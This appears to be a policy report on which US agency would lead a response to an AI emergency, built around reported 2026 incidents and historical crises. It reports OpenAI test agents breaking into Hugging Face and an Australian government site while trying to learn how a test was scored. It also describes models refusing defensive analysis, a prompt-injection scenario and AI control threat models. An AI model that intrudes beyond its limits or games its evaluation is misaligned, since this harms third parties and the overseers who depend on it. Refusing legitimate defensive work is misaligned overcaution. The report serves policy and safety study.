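Information about the White House's role comes from an official who spoke to Reuters for *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). In its account of its response, OpenAI names a security contractor, two research groups and the affected companies, but no government agency. An OpenAI spokesperson did promise to share the technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

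The administration does not appear to have named a lead agency or announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, although one may have met privately. It could also reasonably have decided the intrusion was not significant enough to need one, because Hugging Face had contained it before disclosing it. The stronger reason for a coordinated response was that other companies' agents might do the same somewhere more dangerous, but the severity scale measures only the incident at hand.

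CISA was in a weak position before July. In May, two people familiar with the matter told Axios that CISA had taken a "backseat role" on hacking by advanced models, while the National Cyber Director's office led calls with companies (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In the same article, an industry source said staff cuts had made it harder to know whom to share information with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's silence may also have had an earlier cause. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

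At a security conference in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's loose arrangement, a flexible network of government and industry contacts that could adapt "when there is an event", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The improvised team for Colonial Pipeline gives this approach some support, but Colonial knew that its main contact was the Department of Energy. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI seems to have had such a contact.

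The government's new AI oversight also focused on model releases, while the agents in this case were running inside OpenAI. The framework for advanced models that the White House showed companies in early August had no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one.

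### Companies, outside evaluators and Congress

Hugging Face did most of the emergency work. According to Forlini, its staff tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the job because of their safety rules. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its own models with fewer restrictions. Arranging such access in advance would be a sensible task for CISA.

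Delangue also negotiated directly with OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he asked the company to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, came closest to doing an accident investigator's job. In a 91-page analysis published in August, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for the answers.

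But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's request and examined only events between July 7 and July 13. Those dates excluded the June decision to let the test continue and the days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the attack, the two periods when the conduct of people at the company most needed explaining. The Safety Board does not let an airline choose which days a crash investigation covers.

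Congress asked questions but did not coordinate anything. On July 31, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a joint letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation in September. He accused OpenAI of giving the outside evaluators too little information and demanded internal communications by October 1 (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

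Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The post would give one official clearer responsibility for such cases.

### The intrusion into Australian government systems

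In September 2026, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. The break-in happened on June 19, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

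Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released in parliament to trace how slowly the warning reached the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of past tests, but OpenAI did not tell the agency responsible until September 10. It emailed the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email.

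Australia already had an official responsible for coordinating responses to cyber incidents, but that did not help while the warning sat in another agency's inbox. Once senior officials knew, the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for its handling of the response. Days later it disclosed an intrusion into another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

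### Consumer law, nuisance law and the European Commission

State officials acted more visibly than the federal agencies responsible for cyber incidents. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had misled the public about safety and become a "public nuisance" by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state called the attack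 "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI answered that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July.

These civil claims avoid the main difficulty with the hacking law, because California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. The warnings from May and June may therefore matter more in this case than in a criminal trial. But a court can take years to reach a judgment, and a lawsuit does not coordinate agencies during an emergency.

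The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, took a similar approach. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC can investigate a company's promises and precautions without first deciding whether an intrusion was a crime, but it has no role in Directive 41.

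The European Commission has more specific powers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The attack on Hugging Face ended three weeks before those powers took effect.

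By October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Anthropic had also disclosed intrusions by its own agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, neither the Commission's powers nor the White House framework would cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

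## Who would lead a US response to an AI emergency in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no public law or directive appears to name a lead agency for AI emergencies. If an AI system caused serious harm, officials would have to start from older rules. Directive 41 would apply if the harm came through computer networks, the Stafford Act if the president declared an emergency, and Directive 44 in most other cases. The secretary of homeland security could also claim a coordinating role under Directive 5.

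These rules all date from 2016 or earlier. In 2026 the Trump administration added a task force on AI, and three agencies published voluntary advice about AI systems that act without authorization. On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Offices and documents that once used "AI" now often use "SI" for the same technology.

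### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, 2026. The previous week he had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

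The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Ruberry describes Clayton and Ferguson as co-leaders of the group, so the first reports differed about who was in charge.

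Trump directed the Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI companies. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if the 120 days run from the announcement.

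The Force's announced tasks are policy and outreach, not incident response, although its report could recommend who should lead in an emergency. The announcement doesn't give Clayton authority to direct the FBI, CISA or an AI company.

Trump could still put Clayton in charge of a response at short notice. Clayton would then have the direct access to the president that made Ron Klain useful during the Ebola epidemic, and several of the officials he would need would already be in his group. But Clayton also oversees the country's intelligence agencies, whereas Klain had no department to run. Much of the information Clayton's office holds is classified, which would make it harder for him to brief hospitals, utilities and the public.

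AI companies might also hesitate to admit a failure to a group that includes Ferguson, who heads an agency investigating two of them.

### CISA's absence and staff losses

CISA already works with many of the infrastructure companies that the Force is supposed to consult, but it has been missing from public discussion of the Force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts thought the Force could struggle to work with those companies on AI security without CISA.

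The omission did not change CISA's legal duties or powers, and the agency helped write the October advice on AI incidents, published 12 days after Trump announced the Force. The main harm is probably to planning. If the Force recommends new roles for an emergency, CISA may have little influence on them, despite having the most experience of helping victims.

Lack of staff could be a bigger problem than exclusion from a committee. YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026) reported on November 24 that CISA had lost a third of its staff and still had no confirmed director. YAC News is a small outlet, but its account fits earlier complaints from industry about staff cuts. The article also described hackers reaching systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department within eight days. CISA would normally help a civilian department such as Agriculture recover,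 so an AI emergency that month would have needed the same staff.

CISA has continued to prepare. In November it gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The guidance could help CISA's leaders notice sooner when failures in several industries have a common cause.

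They would still depend on companies choosing to report those failures. The mandatory reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 was awaiting White House review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, CISA had expanded its reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, argued to two House subcommittees that lawmakers needed to "shore up our institutions". His testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to support this argument.

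### The standards center and the White House

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), which carried the story, did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had established the Force and commissioned a separate report on AI's risks from his science advisers.

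This informal arrangement could help in an emergency, because the center's staff could warn the White House about a dangerous model without going through the Commerce Department. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought it might bring the center more prominence and money. Critics worried that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Outsiders would have trouble checking for this, because the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

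An informal arrangement also leaves it unclear who gives the center its instructions. In the first months of COVID-19, FEMA's staff received orders from the White House task force as well as from their own managers. The center's staff could face the same problem if the Commerce Department wanted them to test one model and the White House another.

The center would have few people to spare for either request. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has run both since then.

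### Plans and exercises

The government has recognized the need for a plan since at least July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The document's section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" recommends adding AI to existing emergency procedures to minimize the damage a failure does to critical services.

The plan spread this work among several agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards center's parent institute, was to work with industry on standards and response frameworks. The plan also recommended updating CISA's playbooks for federal agencies responding to cyber incidents, so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI officers and the standards center. These recommendations cover preparation and do not settle which agency would lead.

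Ten months later, the work was still at an early stage. At a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, officials from the institute and the standards center quoted the passage in a presentation titled *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Another presentation at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body after something has gone wrong. Incident response is the work of dealing with the incident. Congress had not designated a body to receive reports of AI incidents.

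*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most detailed federal document. It came out on October 16, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and gives companies ten recommendations for training and testing AI agents. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

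The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. A cybersecurity incident is instead defined by the computer or data under threat. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission could cause a control incident without attacking any network.

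Directive 41 assigns tasks for cyber incidents, so it may not settle who would lead if an AI agent made unauthorized payments through an account it was allowed to use. The Treasury and the banking regulators would know the most about the payments, but they might have nobody who could explain the agent's behavior.

The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then following someone's orders. This exclusion makes sense for a company working out what to fix, but during an emergency investigators may not know for days whether an agent was following an attacker's instructions.

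The ten practices include building ways to stop an agent quickly, running drills, preserving evidence, setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments where companies test models. Companies are not required to follow it. The agencies left severity scoring for future work, so officials have no shared scale for AI control incidents like the six-level scale they use for cyber incidents.

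In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which officials and AI companies talked through an imagined AI security incident. It used the lessons in its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), which explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and what CISA will do with the information. The exercises also let participants meet the people they would have to call in a real incident. But they took place before the staff cuts, and the playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems rather than harm that AI systems cause by themselves.

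### The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department has shown that the government can get a model withdrawn quickly. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

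Earlier that month, Trump had issued an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the government had ended up with something close to a licensing system.

Export controls are an indirect way to stop a dangerous model. They restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they are a powerful threat against a company that sells access to a model around the world. They fit less well when a model causes harm inside the company developing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They would also do little about a model if people had already downloaded its weights, the files needed to run it.

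The June action showed that the Commerce Department had a legal power the other agencies lacked, but it does not establish that Commerce would lead in an emergency either. Commerce would not have the FBI's investigators or CISA's experience with damaged networks, and it might have to decide on a ban before those agencies knew which model was responsible. Withdrawing a model can also disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on it. Commerce would need advice from the agencies that work with those industries, but the public rules do not specify who should collect it.

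### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December, without using any such legal power, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

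Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement of December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA may have achieved part of what it wanted, but the companies made the decision.

The NSA was an obvious agency to ask because it employs some of the country's best cryptographers. But it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret when other agencies wanted to warn the public. NIST sets encryption standards for civilian agencies, and CISA would have to help infrastructure companies replace a broken encryption method. Both would want time to prepare those agencies and companies. If they disagreed with the NSA about when to issue a warning, the White House would probably have to settle the dispute.

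### Who has been warning the public

The FBI and CISA continue to warn about AI separately. On November 30, CISA published an alert saying that hacking tools that use AI agents rely on familiar methods and weaknesses but let attackers work faster and pursue more targets. The next day, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted the bureau's own six-step program for resisting intrusions (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

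The two messages do not conflict, and a company could benefit from following both. Separate messages would be riskier in a fast-moving emergency, because neither agency has final authority if their advice differs.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

One proposal for clearer leadership is to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its sector risk management agency. Presidents have set the list of 16 sectors by directive, so Trump could probably add a seventeenth without Congress.

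This would give AI companies one main government contact before an emergency and require CISA to track the risks to their industry.

Even after the change, CISA still could not order a company to stop training a model or to hand over its records, because sector agencies mostly advise and support. CISA is already the sector agency for information technology, which arguably includes the large AI developers. A new sector would make that responsibility explicit but would not provide the staff to carry it out.

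Much of the harm from an AI failure would still fall in other sectors. If a faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks, the Department of Health and Human Services would continue to work with the hospitals and the Treasury with the banks. CISA would have a stronger claim to deal with the developer, but the president would still have to decide who led the whole response.

### Who would do what

The table covers four tasks that officials would probably face in the first days of an AI emergency. A "named lead" is an agency that a public law or directive makes responsible for coordinating a task.

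| Task | Who has authority | Who has expertise | Named lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The FBI for suspected crimes; the National Transportation Safety Board for transport accidents; the FTC for a company's promises and precautions | The FBI on attackers; the developer, outside evaluators and the standards center on the model | The FBI for cyber incidents; none for other AI failures, except in transport |
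| Restore services | The companies and agencies that own the systems | The owners and their suppliers; sector agencies on the effects of an outage; CISA on damaged networks | CISA for technical help after a cyber incident; FEMA for disaster relief after a Stafford Act declaration |
| Restrict a model | The developer; the Commerce Department through export controls; CISA on civilian agencies' networks; courts, if someone brings a case | The developer; the standards center; the NSA's center on security risks | None |
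| Warn the public | Each agency within its own subject; the affected company about its own systems | CISA and the FBI on attacks; health and other specialist agencies on particular dangers; the developer on the model | None for AI emergencies as a whole |

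## Which patterns an AI incident across many sectors would repeat

The table compares the main cases. "Cost" means the harm that confusion over leadership probably caused, not the total damage.

| Case | Named leader | Actual leader | Source of the dispute | Cost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 800, 1996 | Safety Board, unless it was a crime | Largely the FBI | Unknown cause and two sets of laws | Poor sharing of witnesses and evidence | 2000 law on shifting priority to the FBI |
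| September 11, 2001 | FAA | Nobody overall | The FAA had no fighters and could not order a shootdown | Lost time, especially with American 77 | Direct links and a shorter approval chain |
| Anthrax, 2001 | Several claims | FBI and CDC, separately | Secrecy about evidence both needed | Perhaps a day and a half in closing Brentwood | Permanent liaison and joint training |
| Blackout, 2003 | Homeland security secretary | Utilities; a joint task force investigated | Little dispute | Little | Mandatory grid standards |
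| Katrina, 2005 | Homeland security secretary | FEMA's director, then Admiral Allen | Overlapping posts and separate military commands | Duplicated rescues and late police help | 2006 act and dual-status commanders |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Coast Guard | Coast Guard, relying on BP | Local officials expected disaster-relief rules | Friction and a costly barrier project | None that settled the conflict |
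| Ebola, 2014 | USAID abroad; unclear at home | USAID abroad; several offices at home, then Klain | A foreign outbreak reached Dallas | Weeks of argument | White House office, dissolved in 2018 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | HHS | HHS, the White House task force and FEMA | The lead moved during the response | Conflicting orders to staff | None that settled the roles |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | FBI and CISA for the hack | Energy Department for fuel; Colonial for the restart | Many agencies had some authority | Little | Mandatory pipeline rules |
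| Telecom intrusions, 2024 | FBI, CISA and ODNI, by task | The same agencies, relying on the companies | Little dispute, but little power | Little from the lead itself | None; the review stopped |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | FBI and CISA, by task | The two companies | A crime that became an accident | Perhaps a few days in finding the source | Voluntary advice |

Most of these fixes apply only to the kind of emergency that prompted them, so an AI incident could revive a dispute that the government has already settled for other emergencies. Six patterns appear in more than one case, and some are much more likely to recur than others.

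### Investigators and protectors needing the same evidence

This conflict arises when one agency controls evidence that another needs to protect people, as the FBI did with the Flight 800 wreckage and the anthrax results.

An AI incident meets this condition only partly, because investigators can copy logs and a model's weights. Preserving evidence is harder when the system has to be fixed. If a developer replaces a faulty model or shuts down its agents, investigators may lose the exact version that failed and the record of what it was doing. In a September 2026 opinion article, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, proposed requiring companies to preserve evidence and report serious incidents quickly.

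An AI incident across many sectors is moderately likely to repeat past disputes between agencies. The agencies would probably argue about secrecy and when to make repairs, not about who kept the evidence. A developer could prevent much of this conflict by saving a copy of the AI system before changing it.

### An unknown cause

When the lead agency depends on the cause of a crisis, agencies have to start work before they know which one should lead. An AI incident would very likely repeat this pattern, because the same behavior could come from a bad update, a criminal's hidden instructions or an AI agent acting on its own. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that investigators may not even know whether AI was involved.

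Federal planning follows the same division. Raunak and Cihon described two separate projects, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their misuse or malfunction. This split makes sense for technical guidance, but responders would have to choose which guidance to follow before they knew what had caused the incident.

Misjudging who caused an AI incident could be dangerous. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that the research organization RAND ran in 2025. Players wanted responses that were hard to combine: preparing for war if they suspected China, and getting China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI agent was responsible.

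### Overlapping sector roles

Overlap occurs when an event fits several agencies' responsibilities, as the Colonial shutdown did. An incident that affects several industries at once would almost certainly create overlap, but it is less certain that the overlap would do harm. Colonial was one company with one urgent problem, so the White House could reasonably choose the Energy Department to lead. If hospitals, banks and fuel suppliers fail together, each department can argue that its own problem is the most urgent.

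### A private company holding the facts

BP and Colonial had equipment and knowledge that the government lacked, and an AI developer very likely would too. RAND Europe and two partners ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France about criminals exploiting a fictional model, FlowGPT. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the governments had to rely on the developer's account because they had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves.

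The facts may also be spread among several companies. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, described a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models to steal South Korean bank customers' data and Anthropic's Claude Code to look for places to sell it. If people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer may not know who is running it. When the European exercises introduced such a model in their second half, officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer.

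A developer facing lawsuits would have reason to tell investigators little. Egan and colleagues note that companies became reluctant to help the Cyber Safety Review Board with its telecom investigation, and that it could not compel them. They propose creating an AI review board with subpoena power and giving companies that cooperate some legal protection.

### A named leader without power

Lead officials are weak when they have to coordinate people they cannot command or pay, as the homeland security secretary did in Katrina. An AI incident across many sectors would likely repeat this problem. CISA can order civilian agencies, but not hospitals or banks, to disconnect software. The president's emergency power over international transactions requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so it would poorly suit a case where an American model fails in an American data center.

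The president's public backing or a Stafford Act emergency would help, but neither would give the leader technical control of the model.

### A lead that changes midway

The lead role tends to move to another agency when officials learn something that undermines their first choice, or when the president loses confidence in that agency. Such a change is more likely than not in an AI incident that lasts several days. In RAND's exercises, the players didn't learn that AI agents were responsible until their second meeting, set one week later. A change is unlikely in an incident that ends within a day, because officials would barely have time to make it.

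Changing who leads a crisis response can do more damage when operational teams have to move. Replacing a coordinator in Washington need not interrupt anyone's work, but when operational teams moved from HHS to FEMA in March 2020, some staff no longer knew whose orders to follow.

### One invented incident, hour by hour

According to Curi, executives at AI companies expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. In a smaller, hypothetical case, hospitals, a payment processor and fuel distributors all use agents built on the same model, and its developer updates the model overnight.

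| Time | What happens | Who now has a claim to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | Agents in hospitals across nine states cancel medication orders, and nurses return to paper | HHS, for health care |
| 7 a.m. | The processor's fraud checks reject most card payments | The Treasury, for banks and payments |
| 8 a.m. | Dispatch agents send fuel trucks to the wrong terminals | The Energy Department, for fuel |
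| 9 a.m. | CISA learns that all three use the same model | CISA, for technical help; the homeland security secretary, because several agencies are involved |
| 10 a.m. | An engineer finds hidden instructions in a document the agents had read | The FBI, for a suspected attack |
| 11 a.m. | The developer says its update made agents obey text they should have ignored | No agency, if this is a malfunction |
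| Noon | A governor requests an emergency declaration because hospitals are turning ambulances away | FEMA, if the president agrees |
| 2 p.m. | White House officials meet to choose a leader | Whichever agency the president picks |

Until 9 a.m., each department reasonably believes its problem is limited to one industry. The Treasury does not know about the hospitals, and HHS does not know about the trucks. The problem here is that no single place receives all the reports, not that the departments lack a leader.

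The serious dispute starts at 11 a.m., over interests that Directive 41 does not rank. HHS wants the developer to restore the previous version immediately. The FBI wants to leave a few agents running for another hour, in case the hidden instructions lead to an attacker's server. The Treasury worries that a hasty change to the fraud checks would let thieves through.

At 1 p.m., an hour before the White House meeting, the developer restores the old version on its own authority. Card payments recover by evening. Hospitals spend the night checking which patients missed a dose, and one hospital chain still has the faulty version because it uses the model through an overseas cloud company. The next day, investigators discover that a contractor had left the hidden text in a template as a test. There was no attack, so the FBI has little left to do, and no agency is clearly responsible for finding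 out why the developer released the update.

A leader in place at 9 a.m. could have settled the argument over the shutdown and told hospitals what to expect. That might have saved an hour or two, but only the developer could repair the model.

### Where the comparisons fail

Software can fail faster than any of the past emergencies unfolded, including the September 11 hijackings. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that some AI incidents may move too fast for people to decide how to respond. For accidental failures, he recommends that officials set up automatic circuit breakers in advance, like those that halt stock trading. For an AI system that resists control, he proposes planned steps of increasing severity that officials would have to authorize. Circuit breakers would make the choice of lead agency less important in the first minutes, but someone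 would still have to decide beforehand what triggers them.

There might also be no physical site for a shared command post. In the invented incident, the damage is in nine states and the faulty software is in data centers. Officials would have to coordinate over networks that might be unsafe. For this reason, players in one of RAND's exercises asked for a separate, secure way to communicate.

Officials might be able to switch off an AI model, which they could not do with a hurricane. This is a great advantage when a failure is confined to one company's service. But turning off a model can also stop useful work in hospitals and banks, so officials would have to decide whether to do it. Most of the earlier responses did not involve such a decision. RAND's players doubted that the government could shut down affected machines and infrastructure on a wide scale, and they wanted a list of the systems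 most in need of disconnection. Curi reported that a bill to require a kill switch for advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Deciding when to restart systems could cause another dispute. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies behind and return when restrictions end. Colonial's engineers could decide when their pipeline was safe to restart, but after an attack by AI agents, the hospital, the developer and the FBI might each have a different standard for when restarting is safe.

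Finally, no American agency can simply give orders to a data center in another country. The European exercises found that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. This could help with the payments in the invented incident but not with the hospitals.

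### What AI crisis exercises found about who leads

The 2025 and 2026 exercises produced more evidence about missing plans than about disputes between agencies, partly because of how the organizers assigned the roles.

In RAND's four runs, the players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. They faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues list seven issues that the players' decisions depended on, such as who was responsible and what might be attacked next. Which agency should lead was not on the list. This is weak evidence that the question doesn't matter, because the players were already meeting at the level where the government would settle it. They did want a detailed plan written before the crisis.

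The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, assigned players to separate bodies, including the CIA and the State Department, in an April 2025 exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. This separation made the exercise a better test of coordination. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the players had to deal with conflicting priorities and blind spots. One participant, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every possible threat.

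Without agreed thresholds, the European officials lost time at an earlier stage, debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials wanted clear triggers in advance. American officials have no severity scale for AI failures outside cyber incidents, so they could easily have the same argument.

Curi reported that executives were using company exercises to plan mainly for the political revolt after a catastrophe and for how to educate Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's exercises more broadly, as working through a range of scenarios. The companies would still need to practice with the agencies they would have to call, as Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir did with the FBI and the National Security Agency in CISA's first AI exercise in 2024.

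The government may also fail to retain what it learns. A national preparedness exercise that began in April 2026 was meant to test coordination among federal, state and private organizations. But the government has no formal system for tracking lessons from such exercises, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by Legis1.

### Proposals for settling the lead in advance

One proposal is to choose a default lead agency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends that AI companies notify a single government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that this agency coordinate any containment. The companies and the agency would each have designated contacts, perhaps with a phone line staffed at all hours. In the invented incident, the developer would have known whom to call at 6 a.m. But the 24-hour deadline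 would have been far too long, because the developer restored the model in seven hours.

Egan and colleagues propose making the Commerce Department's AI standards center the lead agency for AI risks. They estimate that it would need 100 employees and $59.2 million a year, about six times its current budget. Even with that money, the center would know much more about the AI model than about running a hospital on paper records, so it would be better as a technical adviser than as the overall leader.

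The default could also vary with the type of crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend assigning a lead institution to each type in advance, which they think would take few resources. They studied cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and the use of AI to seize power. Assigning leads by type works well if the type is obvious, but the hypothetical incident looked like a malfunction, then an attack, then a malfunction again.

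A written handoff rule would help with such changes. Congress could adapt the 2000 law on transport accidents. The new rule should explain how the lead returns when suspicion fades and give both sides access to the logs throughout. Without these additions, the hidden text at 10 a.m. could have given the FBI control of the evidence just as hospitals needed it.

Assigning leads by task, as Directive 41 does for cyber incidents, avoids much of this, because people can start work without knowing the cause. For AI, the president would have to add leads for restricting a model and for investigating a malfunction. Someone would also have to settle conflicts between tasks, such as the 11 a.m. dispute over the shutdown.

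A standing coordinator could do that. Egan and colleagues suggest a permanent working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws similar lessons from nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity, where organizations promise in advance to notify one another, use compatible procedures and have a regular place to meet. A permanent group would know its contacts before an emergency, unlike a czar who starts in the middle of one. But its two leaders could give conflicting instructions, and a later president could close it.

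Of these options, assigning a lead agency to each task fits the cases best, because the cause was so often uncertain at first. This would work better with one coordinator who could settle disputes and a default contact for the companies.

### Whether capacity and information matter more

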